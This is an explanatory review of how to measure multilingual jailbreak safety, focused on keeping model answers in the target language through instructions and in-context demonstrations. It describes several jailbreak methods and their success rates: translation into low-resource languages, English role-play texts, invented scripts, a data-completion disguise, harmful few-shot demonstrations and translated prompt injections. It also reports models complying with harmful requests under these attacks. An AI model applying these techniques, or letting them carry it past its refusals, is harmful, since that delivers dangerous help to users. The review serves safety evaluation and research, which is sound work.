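# Keeping jailbreak responses in a target language: in-context learning and the measurement of multilingual safety

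## Why the language of the answer matters

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. English dominates the training text, but the text includes enough of other languages that one model can usually hold a conversation in dozens of them. Developers then put the model through safety training, a second and much smaller round of training in which it learns to refuse requests for harmful help, such as how to rob someone or launder money. Most work on safety training has dealt with English. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trace models' safety problems in other languages to safety training that doesn't properly cover the many languages learned in the first round.

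A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to give the help it learned to refuse. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in a role-play or a false excuse. Others just translate it into a low-resource language, meaning one with little text available for training. The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR):

ASR = answers judged to be harmful help ÷ harmful requests put to the model

Studies differ in which answers they count as successful attacks when calculating ASR. *IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model as a judge and counts only answers that it scores 4 or 5, so an answer with some usable but incomplete harmful content, which scores 3, is not a success. *Comprehensive Evaluation of ChatGPT Reliability Through Multilingual Inquiries* (Puttaparthi, Tang and colleagues, 2023) had people read the answers and counted a jailbreak if any part of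 an answer gave practical help. An ASR of 10% therefore means something different in each study.

In-context learning is when a model picks up a task or pattern from its prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The standard method is to put demonstrations, which are worked examples of a request and its answer, in the prompt before the real request. If a prompt contains three cooking questions in Swahili, each followed by an answer in Swahili, the model will probably answer a fourth question in Swahili too, even without being told which language to use. A plain instruction to answer in Swahili has the same aim. Both are response-language constraints, meaning anything in the prompt intended to fix the language of the answer.

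### A question in Swahili, an answer in English

Suppose someone asks a model in Swahili how to cook pilau and gets a good recipe in English. The model understood the question, but we can't tell whether it can write a recipe in Swahili.

Now suppose an evaluator testing safety in Swahili sends a harmful request in place of the pilau question and gets a polite refusal in English. The exchange tests whether the model understands Swahili well enough to recognise the request, and whether its safety training works when it writes English. Logging the result as "Swahili: refused" would be misleading, because the exchange can't show that safety holds when the model writes Swahili if it wrote none. A harmful answer in English would be just as uninformative on that point.

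The difference could be real because a model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on both the request and the words already written. A model that learned to refuse mostly from English sentences may or may not still refuse once its answer has begun in Swahili.

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in Swahili. It answers 40 in English, none harmfully, and 60 in Swahili, 12 of them harmfully. The reported ASR is 12%, but the ASR among the Swahili answers is 20%. The evaluator can't fully correct for this by discarding the English answers, because the 60 requests answered in Swahili may differ from the other 40. They may be easier to discuss in Swahili, for instance. It would be better to have all 100 answers in Swahili from the start.

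Models do not always answer in the language of the request. Deng and colleagues found that Llama2-chat, an open model from Meta, could understand non-English requests but mostly answered in English. Its unsafe rate on Swahili requests was only 2.86%, but this may not show how safe it is when it answers in Swahili. A further 38.41% of its answers to Swahili requests were irrelevant or incoherent, which is a separate problem. A group of government AI safety institutes found a similar language problem when they tested two open-weight models in ten languages. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report answers that mixed languages in every language except English and French, including an answer to a purely Telugu question that switched between Telugu and English.

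English answers can't be assumed to make a model look safer than it is. Mondal and colleagues gave a model Punjabi requests about illegal activity, and the ASR rose from 68.89% with its ordinary answers to 82.22% when it was instructed to reply only in English. They think weak Punjabi had hidden the harm, because a model that writes a language badly gives short or muddled answers, which a judge won't count as successes. Changing only the instruction about the answer's language thus moved the score by 13 percentage points, but the comparison covers one harm category in one language, so it can't establish which way the error usually runs.

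### MultiJail and its two scenarios

The dataset behind much of this work is MultiJail, which Deng and colleagues built in 2023. It has 315 harmful requests in English, 15 from OpenAI's GPT-4 report and 300 from a collection that Anthropic had gathered by having people attack its models. Native speakers translated each one into nine other languages, which makes 3,150 requests in all. The nine fall into three groups by their share of Common Crawl, a huge scrape of the web that many developers train on:

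- Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, each above 1%
- Arabic, Korean and Thai, between 0.1% and 1%
- Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, below 0.1%

The requests serve in two scenarios. In the "unintentional" one, the model receives the translated request and nothing else, as it might from an ordinary user who speaks that language. In the "intentional" one, the translated request follows an English jailbreak text, a role-play that the researchers took from a public website. These are the percentages of unsafe answers from the two OpenAI models in the main experiment:

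| Language of the request | ChatGPT, request alone | GPT-4, request alone | ChatGPT, with English jailbreak text | GPT-4, with English jailbreak text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63 | 0.95 | 72.06 | 28.25 |
| Swahili | 7.94 | 6.35 | 83.49 | 43.49 |
| Bengali | 28.25 | 12.70 | 83.17 | 38.41 |
| Average of the nine non-English languages | 10.19 | 5.96 | 80.92 | 40.71 |

With the request alone, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to about 25 of the 315 Swahili requests and 2 of the English ones. With the jailbreak text added, the request language makes much less difference. Deng and colleagues suspect that the jailbreak text largely determines the model's response. When they translated that text too, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate fell from 80.92% to 58.66%, with the steepest drops in the low-resource languages, perhaps because the model could no longer fully interpret the text's instructions.

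These figures measure the effect of the *request* language. Deng and colleagues ran every answer through Google Translate into English and had GPT-4 label the result as safe, unsafe or invalid. This procedure doesn't detect answers that were already in English, and the published tables don't break the answers down by the language they were written in. For the unintentional scenario this may not matter much, since Puttaparthi and colleagues observed that ChatGPT replies by default in the language of the question. The intentional scenario is more doubtful, because most of the prompt is in English and MultiJail doesn't include an instruction to answer in the other language. Puttaparthi and colleagues added such an instruction when they mixed English into their own questions, to keep ChatGPT from drifting into English.

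The 2023 rates also no longer describe current models. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) tested newer models on the MultiJail requests in English and four low-resource languages, and only a DeepSeek model exceeded 10% (17.4% in isiZulu, 13.0% in Swahili). Every model was still safest in English. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found a similar but smaller gap, with Llama-3.1-8B giving no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts and 8 to the same prompts in Swahili. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which covers leading open models, concludes that English results do not predict safety in other languages. So there is still a gap to measure, but with rates this low, a modest number of answers in the wrong language could obscure it.

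### Do attackers "typically" use in-context learning?

Attackers have their own reasons to care about the language of the answer. *Tongue-Tied* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025), a paper mainly about jailbreaking models by teaching them new languages, makes a claim about how attackers control it. A related-work paragraph headed "Do not speak English" first cites three works on attacks that prompt a model to respond in low-resource languages, then calls forcing non-English answers a key pattern in these attacks. It ends by saying that the attacks "typically leverage in-context learning techniques" to keep answers strictly in the target language. That last sentence has no citation, so the natural reading is that it describes the three works.

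Their methods are as follows.

- Upadhayay and Behzadan (2024), in *Sandwich Attack*, set the response language by instruction: the model receives a translated harmful request among harmless questions in other languages, and must answer each question in its own language.
- Puttaparthi and colleagues relied on translation alone in their first experiment, which put 30 questions to ChatGPT in 121 languages, and on an added instruction in the next two.
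- Deng and colleagues relied on translating the request in both scenarios, and the English text they added in the second one tells the model to drop its scruples without naming a language for the answer.

None of the three describes using demonstrations to keep responses in a target language. The harmless questions in the Sandwich attack come closest, but they have no answers, so the model has no example to follow. Deng and colleagues do use demonstrations, but to generate safety-training data for a defence.

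So the works cited for the claim don't support "typically". The claim would fit two of the three papers if "in-context learning" meant anything a model does because of its prompt, including following an instruction to answer in Vietnamese. But Upadhayay and Behzadan say they follow the definition in a 2022 paper by Min and colleagues about demonstrations for their own experiment. The broader definition would also cover nearly every jailbreak ever written, which would make the claim uninformative.

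Part of the confusion may date from a year earlier, when *Sandwich Attack* summarized MultiJail as reaching its 80.92% and 40.71% "by asking the model to answer in different languages". The MultiJail paper describes no such request. Anyone who remembered the experiment that way would naturally class it with attacks that force the response language. That description fits one experiment in *Tongue-Tied* itself, which uses worked examples to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write in an invented script, but it is not an accurate account of the earlier literature.

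An evaluator who picks demonstrations because attackers have supposedly settled on them is relying on a claim with little support. Demonstrations may still work well, since none of this evidence shows otherwise.

### Two reasons to keep English out of the answer

Attackers try to keep English out of the response because it seems to lead to refusals. Upadhayay and Behzadan noticed that Llama-2 would often begin its reply in English and then decline the harmful question, and they guessed that English text in the response triggered the safety training. They then designed prompts that gave the model as little reason as possible to use English. They support their guess with a handful of side-by-side examples, but one of the models they tested, Google's Bard, gave harmful answers even when the prompt contained English.

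Telling a model which language to answer in seems to do little for an attacker on its own. Puttaparthi and colleagues took 1,681 translated questions that ChatGPT had already refused and asked for the answer in a different, randomly chosen language. Only 27 (1.61%) produced a jailbreak. In 36.70% of cases the answer was irrelevant or unintelligible, or showed that ChatGPT had misread the question.

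As the pilau example shows, an evaluator wants answers in the target language because an English answer tests something different. Vij and colleagues suggest that future joint tests add something to the prompt to keep the output in the intended language. In a companion exercise on AI agents, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), Kenya's institute assessed both language fidelity and refusal behaviour in Swahili.

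An attacker and an evaluator might use the same prompt, but the attacker can discard every failure and keep the one answer that worked. The evaluator has to count every response, including fluent refusals in Swahili. Unlike the attacker, the evaluator also has to worry that the constraint that makes the test valid may itself weaken refusals, if the guess about English is right. The score would then partly reflect the constraint rather than what a Swahili speaker meets in ordinary use. The subject from here on is how an evaluator can run a test that avoids both problems.

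## Ways to hold the answer in one language

It makes sense to test a response-language constraint on harmless requests first, because refusals don't interfere. If a model doesn't stay in Korean when asked what concrete is made of, the same constraint probably won't keep it in Korean when the question is dangerous.

When a model answers wholly or partly in a language the user didn't want, the problem is usually called language confusion. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues introduced the term in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) and sorted the errors by size. Sometimes the whole answer is in the wrong language, as when Llama 3 70B was asked in Japanese for an article about rowing and wrote it in English. Sometimes the error affects a line or more, as when Mixtral 8x7B began a Chinese list of uses for oil and switched to German partway through the first item. The smallest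 error is a single word, like the English "would" that Command R inserted into a Korean sentence about online safety.

Some language mixing is normal. Japanese writers use the abbreviation "AI", and programmers write "Python" in any language. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, point out that a rule allowing only one language per answer would penalize this ordinary usage along with the errors. *TLPO* (2026) handles the ambiguity by scoring its models twice, once treating English words as neutral and once counting any English as confusion. A safety evaluator can probably be lenient about individual words, since "Python" in a Thai answer hardly affects what the evaluation measures. A whole line of English matters much more because it can contain a refusal.

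### The benchmark and its two pass rates

Marchisio and colleagues also built the Language Confusion Benchmark, which much of the later work uses. It covers 15 languages, nine in Latin script (English, French, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Turkish, Indonesian and Vietnamese) and six in other scripts (Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Russian). It doesn't include Thai, Bengali, Swahili or Javanese, which are all in MultiJail.

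The benchmark has two settings. In the monolingual setting, which has 2,600 prompts, a user writes in one language and expects an answer in the same language without asking for it. The cross-lingual setting has 4,500 prompts, each an English request with an English instruction to answer in another language. The original experiments limited each answer to 100 tokens, which are words or word fragments. A program called fastText then identified the language of each line. Because fastText is unreliable on short text, the researchers skipped lines of four words or fewer and left out prompts that called for lists or one-word answers.

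The benchmark's two main measures are:

Line-level pass rate (LPR) = answers with every line in the right language ÷ all answers

Word-level pass rate (WPR) = answers with no wrong-language line and no stray word ÷ answers with no wrong-language line

Suppose a model gives 100 answers that should be in Korean, and 12 of them contain at least one line in another language. The line-level pass rate (LPR) is 88%. If 8 of the other 88 answers contain a stray English word, the word-level pass rate (WPR) is 80/88, or 90.9%. The share of all answers with neither fault is 80%, lower than either rate.

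WPR means little without LPR, because a model that answers in English 99 times out of 100 can still have a WPR of 100% if its one Korean answer has no words in the wrong language. LPR is closer to the in-language rate (the share of answers in the target language) that a safety evaluator needs, but it is strict because one English line in a ten-line answer counts as a failure. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) uses a more lenient measure. It calculates the share of each answer's lines that are in the wrong language and averages this over all the answers, so the same ten-line answer would count as 10% wrong.

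WPR also has a large gap, because it checks for English dictionary words only in the six languages it covers that have non-Latin scripts. In languages with Latin script, it checks only for characters from outside the script, so it misses an English word in a Spanish or Indonesian sentence. Swahili, which also uses Latin script, would have the same problem if someone added it.

In *Large Language Models are Easily Confused*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) offer a graded alternative called language confusion entropy. They calculate it from the mix of languages in the output, and it can pick up stray words in any of those languages. In the cross-lingual setting, however, they treat both the language of the instruction and the requested language as expected. Their formula therefore gives the same score to output that is 90% German and 10% English as to the reverse, which makes it a poor tool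 for catching English answers.

### Translating the request and adding an instruction

The easiest constraint is to write the request in the target language, which an evaluator has to do anyway. In 2024 this was enough for some models but not for others. Marchisio and colleagues measured a monolingual LPR of 98.9% for GPT-4o and 98.6% for Cohere's Command R, but only 46.0% for Llama 3 70B, which answered none of the Korean prompts entirely in Korean.

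The cause seems to be the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The base version of Llama 3 70B, without this training, scored 94.8%. When Marchisio and colleagues trained the base version of Command R on English instructions alone, its LPR fell from 86.2% to 77.8%. When 10% of the training examples were in other languages, its LPR rose to 98.3% instead. Meta's next release, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 99.0%, so the weakness was fixable.

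An explicit instruction adds one sentence to the prompt. In the cross-lingual setting, where the rest of the prompt is in English, GPT-4o scored 92.4%, Llama 3.1 70B 81.4% and Command R 68.1%. The instruction has to overcome an English request in this setting, so these lower scores don't show that an instruction is weaker than a translated request. The benchmark doesn't include a request in the target language with an instruction added, which is the combination a safety evaluator would most naturally use.

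The position of the language instruction can affect LPR. Marchisio and colleagues found that Command R had an LPR of 86.7% when a separate sentence such as "Reply in French" came at the start of the prompt, 85.1% when it came at the end, and only 69.0% when the language was part of the task itself, as in a request to write an essay in Korean. GPT-4 was less sensitive, with 93.0%, 95.0% and 91.7% respectively. A separate sentence is therefore the safer choice.

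An instruction to answer in one language works less well when the request is complicated. GPT-4o scored over 97% on each of the two simpler sets of cross-lingual prompts but 82.1% on the complex set, where one prompt might ask for an extraction, five quiz questions and a summary. The complex prompts were also much longer, but the researchers found no clear relationship between length and score, so they attribute the lower score to complexity.

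### Adding demonstrations

Demonstrations cost the most. Someone has to write or translate them and check the result, and they make every prompt longer. Marchisio and colleagues tried them on both versions of Command R, with these line-level pass rates (in per cent):

| Model and prompt | Monolingual | Cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|
| Command R Base, request alone | 86.2 | 1.1 |
| Command R Base, question-and-answer layout | 85.3 | 20.9 |
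| Command R Base, 1 demonstration | 94.1 | 90.7 |
| Command R Base, 5 demonstrations | 99.0 | 95.0 |
| Command R, request alone | 98.6 | 68.1 |
| Command R, 1 demonstration | 68.3 | 82.9 |

Five demonstrations nearly eliminated monolingual confusion in Command R Base and raised its cross-lingual LPR from almost zero to 95%. But a base model is trained to continue text, and this one often translated non-English instructions instead of answering them. Much of the improvement may therefore come from getting the model to answer at all. A question-and-answer format without any demonstrations was enough to raise cross-lingual LPR to 20.9%.

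The demonstrations were also never in the target language. Marchisio and colleagues explain in a footnote that they wanted to show the model the task without revealing which language to write in. In the cross-lingual setting, a model that had to answer in Arabic might first see an English question with an instruction to answer in French, followed by a French answer. This teaches the model to follow the language instruction. The tuned Command R improved by about 15 percentage points after one such example.

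In the monolingual setting, where there was no instruction to obey, the single demonstration sharply lowered Command R's LPR in three languages. It fell from 99.5% to 5.5% on English requests, from 98.5% to 17.0% in Chinese and from 100% to 23.7% in Hindi, while French barely changed. Marchisio and colleagues attribute this to the model's difficulty with demonstrations in other languages. The model most likely copied the language of the demonstration, since it is hard to see why else it would stop answering English questions in English. If so, a demonstration in the target language should help keep the answer in that language, but this experiment didn't test one.

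Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, come closer to what an evaluator would do. They gave base models three demonstrations in French or Spanish, machine-translated and then corrected by hand, and had GPT-4 rate from 1 to 5 whether the answers were in the expected language. The average was 4.39 without demonstrations and 4.87 with them. The instruction-tuned versions of the same models reached 4.94 without demonstrations. The prompts with demonstrations also contained a general instruction, so the improvement can't be attributed to the demonstrations alone. French and Spanish are also easy cases compared with Javanese.

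An evaluator who can't find anyone to write Javanese demonstrations has little reason to expect that demonstrations in a related language will work. In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark on six small models with four demonstrations per prompt, pairing each demonstration language with each target language. They found no strong link between the similarity of the two languages and the amount of confusion. Demonstrations in non-Latin scripts caused less confusion in other target languages than those in Latin script. The pattern of confusion also varied a good deal between models, so demonstrations that work for one model need to be checked again on the next.

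For an instruction-tuned model, this favours starting with a translated request and a separate instruction to answer in the target language, and adding demonstrations only if too few answers to harmless requests are still in that language. Demonstrations may also change how often the model refuses, so they are best avoided when the instruction alone is enough.

### Why models slip

At each step of an answer, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one of the likelier tokens. Marchisio and colleagues looked at 15 Chinese answers from Command R and found nine places, in five of the answers, where the text switched to English. At these "confusion points", the software had an average of 3.56 tokens to choose from, compared with 1.61 elsewhere. Nine cases are very few, but they suggest that the switches happen where no single token is much likelier than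 the others.

Sampling temperature should matter, because a higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut Command R's monolingual WPR from 97.2% to 86.5%, and its Japanese WPR from 96.9% to 74.5%. LPR fell by only two points, from 98.8% to 96.8%. A low temperature therefore reduces stray words but does much less to prevent answers written entirely in the wrong language.

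Setting the temperature to 0, so that the software always takes the most probable token, doesn't always keep the answer in the right language. Zhang and colleagues examined confusion points in Qwen3-8B and found that the wrong-language token was the most probable one 56.74% of the time, but a token in the right language was among the top three in 99.29% of cases.

Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, examined Llama3-8B's layers, each of which refines the output of the one before, to see where the ranking goes wrong. They applied TunedLens, a tool that shows which tokens a model would favour if it stopped at a given layer, to answers in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese. English tokens dominated the early and middle layers in all four languages. When the model answered in the correct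 language, tokens in that language overtook English in the last few layers, but this switch did not happen just before a confusion point. The researchers conclude that Llama3-8B works in a largely English-based internal space and produces the wrong language when its final layers fail to convert the result into the target language.

They then tested how much depends on the confusion point itself. At each confusion point, they replaced the original model's wrong-language token with the one produced by a version of Llama3-8B that had multilingual instruction training. Changing that one token raised the average LPR across the 15 languages from 36.5% to 68.9%, compared with 96.8% for the multilingual version itself. The gain was larger in Arabic (33% to 71%) than in Turkish (33% to 50%). On average, about a third of answers needed only one better token to stay in the right language, while nearly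 another third still failed. This fits the idea that each token in an answer depends on the tokens already written.

In a second experiment, the researchers switched off the 100 neurons whose influence at confusion points dropped the most after multilingual training. Neurons are the small units that make up a layer, and Llama3-8B has 14,336 in each. Across the 14 non-English languages, the share of lines in the right language rose from 35.7% to 77.8%. This share isn't directly comparable with the 68.9% pass rate. Switching off the neurons that most often appeared important at confusion points left the share almost unchanged, at 35.8%. The edited model did almost as well as the original on two general language tasks.

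Neither intervention is much use for a safety test, because the evaluator wants to know about the model that people use. Nie and colleagues studied the monolingual setting in one model unusually prone to answering in English, so other models may switch languages for other reasons. In their experiments, the right word was often already close to being the most probable one, which offers an explanation for why a little text in the prompt can have such a large effect.

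### Newer models

The 2024 scores are mostly out of date, since newer models do better on simple tasks, with some exceptions. Zhang and colleagues gave several 2025 models a translation test in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet and counted the answers with even one misplaced Latin character. The rate was 0.67% for GPT-5-Chat, 0.50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.35% for Claude Sonnet 4, but 5.07% for Qwen3-235B. These figures would include answers entirely in English, so the first three models must rarely have given them. Translation is an easy test, though, because the whole task is to write in a particular language.

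Harder tasks can still break the constraint. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) tested a combination missing from the benchmark. They gave models maths problems in the target language and told them to reason and answer in that language. The problems covered eight languages and four levels of difficulty. With Chinese problems, OLMo-3-7B-Think gave 77.6% of its answers in Chinese at the easiest level and 13.9% at the next. Between the same two levels, a small DeepSeek model's share of answers in Swahili fell from 85.3% to 1.6%.

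The same DeepSeek model solved 4.5% of the easiest problems, when it was mostly answering in Swahili, and 35.7% of the harder ones, when it had almost stopped doing so. Shafique and Marchisio suggest that models solve more problems by shifting to a language they handle better. If so, keeping a weak model in Swahili may also make its answers worse and so hide harm, as Mondal and colleagues suspected with Punjabi.

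Larger models did much better. Gemma-3-12B and two versions of Qwen3-30B kept at least 90% of their answers in the target language in all eight languages, even on the hardest problems. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B worked through every Arabic problem in another language, mainly English, and then answered in Arabic. So an answer in the target language doesn't show that the model reasoned in that language, which matters if the model decides whether to refuse while reasoning.

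A model's reasoning can also be pushed into the target language. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models told which language to use still tended to reason in English. A technique the paper calls "prompt hacking" brought more of the reasoning into the target language, particularly in low-resource languages, but sometimes made the final answers less consistent.

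Other text in the prompt can interfere too. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026), one irrelevant Hindi sentence placed before factual questions in English made Llama-3.1-8B switch to Hindi script in 58% of its answers. Nie and colleagues had found this model nearly perfect on the monolingual benchmark. The other four models kept their error rates steady but declined to answer more often. An irrelevant *English* paragraph had a stronger effect, with all five models declining to answer at least 80% of the questions.

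Those were harmless questions, so safety training is unlikely to explain why the model didn't answer. Evaluators who add text to a prompt to control the response language need to know how often that text stops the model from answering harmless requests. Those requests should be about as long and complicated as the harmful ones, because a constraint that works for a pilau recipe may fail on a request with six steps.

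## What the studies with demonstrations found

Two studies gave a model harmful requests along with worked examples and a required language or script for the answer. Harmful answers were far more common outside English in one study and less common in the other. Neither study used demonstrations in a natural target language, so neither directly shows how such demonstrations affect refusals.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an invented script

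Upadhayay and Behzadan wanted to know whether a model would still refuse in a language it had just learned. In one experiment in *Tongue-Tied*, they used examples in the prompt to teach Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, to write in a language they call only a "new language". It was probably the invented script in the one demonstration prompt they publish, which replaces every letter of English with a foreign character.

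They then sent harmful requests in the new language. Of 100 answers, 57 were unsafe, 42 were safe and one was neutral. The 95% confidence interval for the unsafe share (Wilson method) is about 47% to 66%.

Upadhayay and Behzadan give an ASR of 0% for English requests in their text, but the English row of their results table has 100 in the "unsafe" column and 0 in the "safe" column. The two numbers were probably swapped, since the paper's argument depends on English being safer, and it would be remarkable if Claude had helped with all 100 harmful requests in plain English. But if the table is right, the new language made Claude safer. Anyone who quotes the 57% against a baseline of 0% should mention the conflict.

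Upadhayay and Behzadan also don't say whether the English requests came with demonstrations. If those requests had none, the rise from 0% to 57% could be due to the demonstrations, the script or both. The result covers only one model, because the others they tried gave no coherent answers.

Even with a clean baseline, the request and the answer changed script together. Claude may have failed to recognize a harmful request in strange spelling, or it may have recognized the request and then failed to refuse because it was writing in the new script. A response-language constraint is meant to test only the second possibility.

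An invented script is also a poor stand-in for a natural language. Claude was presumably trained on a lot of Swahili but on nothing in this script. The experiment may have more in common with jailbreaks that hide a request in a cipher, which were already known to get past safety training.

### Teaching the language by training instead

The same paper has a larger set of results from fine-tuning, which differs from in-context learning because it changes a model's weights, but tests the same idea. Upadhayay and Behzadan trained five copies of a Llama 3 model, each on harmless instructions and answers in one of three languages: Newari, which is spoken in Nepal; Newari with the letters of each word reversed; and the invented script. Two of the copies also learned to translate between English and the new language. Upadhayay and Behzadan also fine-tuned a sixth model, from OpenAI, on only 4,000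 examples. They call it GPT-4o mini in one place and GPT-4o in another.

These are the numbers of unsafe answers out of 100:

| What the model learned | Request in English | Request in the new language |
|---|---|---|
| Newari | 32 | 44 |
| Reversed Newari | 28 | 65 |
| Invented script | 32 | 59 |
| Newari, plus translation | 44 | 49 |
| Reversed Newari, plus translation | 42 | 67 |
| New language, OpenAI model | 7 | 31 |

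All six models were less safe in the new language. Among the Llama models, the gap was 25 points or more for the two artificial languages, but only 12 and 5 points for Newari, the one natural language. The evidence is therefore weakest in the case most like a real safety test, since a 5-point gap between two sets of 100 answers could easily be chance.

Upadhayay and Behzadan also added demonstrations to the requests for the model that had learned the invented script. It gave 56 unsafe answers with demonstrations and 59 without, so they made almost no difference. This is a weak test, though, because the model's training examples had the same layout as the demonstrations, so it may have had nothing left to learn from them.

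To find out why the new languages were less safe, the researchers put 51 harmful questions to each of four Llama models in its new language. At each of the model's 32 layers, they measured how much probability went to English tokens and how much to tokens in the new language. The new language's probability rose only from about layer 25. In those last layers, the models gave English more probability when their answers turned out to be safe than when they turned out to be unsafe. The researchers conclude that English works as a "safety anchor".

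That is only a correlation, and the causation could run the other way. If a model learned to refuse mostly in English, the decision to refuse might itself make English words more likely. The comparison between models also fits the anchor idea poorly. The two models that had learned to translate put more probability on English than their counterparts, yet they gave slightly more unsafe answers (47 versus 36 for Newari, and 16 versus 14 for reversed Newari). All four were fine-tuned Llama models, so the analysis can't show what happened inside Claude.

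*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) offers a rival account. It describes experiments on a "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's internal activity that accompanies refusal. The researchers extracted this pattern from English data and removed it while models answered harmful requests in other languages, then repeated the test with patterns from three other languages. If the pattern is universal across languages, refusal doesn't depend on the model leaning towards English words.

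### One attack, four answer languages

The study with the opposite result is a single-author pilot, *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* (Addagada, September 2026). It tested whether an in-context attack gets stronger when the model has to answer in another language. The attack disguises a harmful request as the last unfinished item in a data-completion exercise, after five harmless items. Addagada ran it on two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Flash-Lite, with 30 general harmful requests and 30 about financial crime.

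The five items and the rest of the prompt stayed in English throughout. A single added instruction set the language of the answer. So although the attack uses examples, they did nothing to demonstrate the target language, and the study is really a test of an instruction. These are the attack success rates in per cent, with about 30 requests behind each figure:

| Model and requests | Plain request in English | Attack, English answer | Spanish | Hindi | Arabic |
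|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite, general | 3.4 | 80.0 | 72.4 | 46.7 | 56.7 |
| Flash, general | 0.0 | 89.7 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 69.0 |
| Flash-Lite, financial | 6.7 | 96.7 | 90.0 | 69.0 | 100.0 |
| Flash, financial | 0.0 | 100.0 | 62.1 | 60.0 | 33.3 |

Eleven of the twelve non-English rates are lower than the English rate in the same row. The exception, Arabic for Flash-Lite on financial requests, is higher by about one request. Addagada calculates that a split this lopsided would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time. That figure is too low, because the twelve comparisons aren't independent. The three comparisons in each row share one English rate, so if that rate were high by chance, all three languages would look weaker.

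The direction of the result is still fairly convincing. It held up in a second run with 20 requests per condition, with both the original Gemini judge and a DeepSeek judge. The size of the effect is much less certain. Only five of the eleven drops are statistically significant on their own, and three of those are in the last row.

Addagada attributes part of the drop to vaguer answers in the weaker languages, and a check of the answers found that Flash had often replied to the financial requests in English anyway. So the lower rates don't necessarily mean that the models refused more often in Hindi or Arabic.

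The study also tested the plain request only in English. Without a plain request in the target language, it can't show whether the attack and the language reinforce each other, because the effect of the language alone is unknown.

### Why the two results can both be true

If the text of *Tongue-Tied* is right, Claude's English rate started at 0% and could only rise. Addagada's English rates, by contrast, started between 80% and 100%, so they had far more room to fall than to rise.

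*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a different kind of attack, in which someone plants instructions in material that the model will read. The researchers translated English attack texts that an automated search had found against Gemini 2.0 into German, Spanish, French and Chinese. Translation lowered the success rate of 74% of the texts, especially the strongest ones, while some of the weaker texts succeeded more often.

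This is roughly what selection alone would produce. The search kept whatever wording worked best in English, so almost any change to the best texts would make them worse. Addagada didn't search for wording, but the attack was still designed in English and already performs close to its maximum. Neither study shows that answering in another language generally makes a model safer or less safe.

### What else a demonstration carries

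Suppose an evaluator adds five harmless Swahili questions to a prompt, each with a helpful answer in Swahili, and the ASR goes up. The demonstrations show the model which language to use, but they also show it a layout and five examples of an assistant complying with a request. Any of these could have changed how often the model refuses.

Demonstrations can affect refusals when language plays no part. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, gave models examples of an assistant helping with harmful requests. On one set of requests, ten examples raised the ASR from 1% to 87% for Vicuna, a small open model, and from 0% to 46% for GPT-4. Two examples of an assistant refusing had the opposite effect, cutting the ASR of a different attack on Vicuna from 60% to 4%.

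Wei and colleagues explain this by treating a model as a mixture of two modes, a harmful one and a safe one. Safety training leaves the harmful mode with very little weight, and each demonstration then works as evidence about which mode is in play. Their assumptions amount to this rule:

odds of the harmful mode after *k* demonstrations = starting odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × r_k

Here each r is how many times more likely the demonstrated answer is in the harmful mode than in the safe one. Suppose the harmful mode starts with a weight of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and each harmful demonstration has an r of 3. Five of them multiply the odds by 3^5, or 243, which raises the weight to about 71%. A demonstration of a refusal has an r below 1, so it lowers the odds.

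Both modes would answer a harmless question, such as one about pilau, in much the same way, so a harmless demonstration should have an r close to 1 and hardly change the odds. If that were true, an evaluator could add harmless Swahili examples without worrying about their effect on refusals.

Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested almost exactly this prediction. They gave four open models a fixed number of harmful demonstrations (8, 16 or 32), added varying numbers of harmless ones, and measured how often the models complied with 1,404 harmful requests. The prediction held for only one model, OLMo-3.1-32B. Adding harmless demonstrations made Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B comply less and made GPT-OSS-20B comply very slightly more.

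The fitted coefficients imply that 32 harmless demonstrations cut Llama's odds of complying by nearly half, so a rate of 40% would fall to about 26%. For GPT-OSS-20B, the same number of demonstrations would raise the odds by about 12%. All of these prompts also contained harmful demonstrations, which an evaluator wouldn't use, so these estimates don't apply directly to an evaluator's prompts.

The effect also depends on how developers trained the model. Dai and Patel ran the same test on an earlier version of OLMo that had learned only by imitating example answers, and the harmless demonstrations did increase that version's harmful compliance. The increase disappeared after the next training stage, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. An evaluator therefore can't measure the effect on one model and assume that another will show the same effect.

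Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, seem to contradict the Llama result. They filled prompts with up to 128,000 tokens of examples and found that harmless question-and-answer pairs produced at least as many successful attacks on Llama models as harmful pairs. Even meaningless filler text worked. They conclude that prompt length matters more than content.

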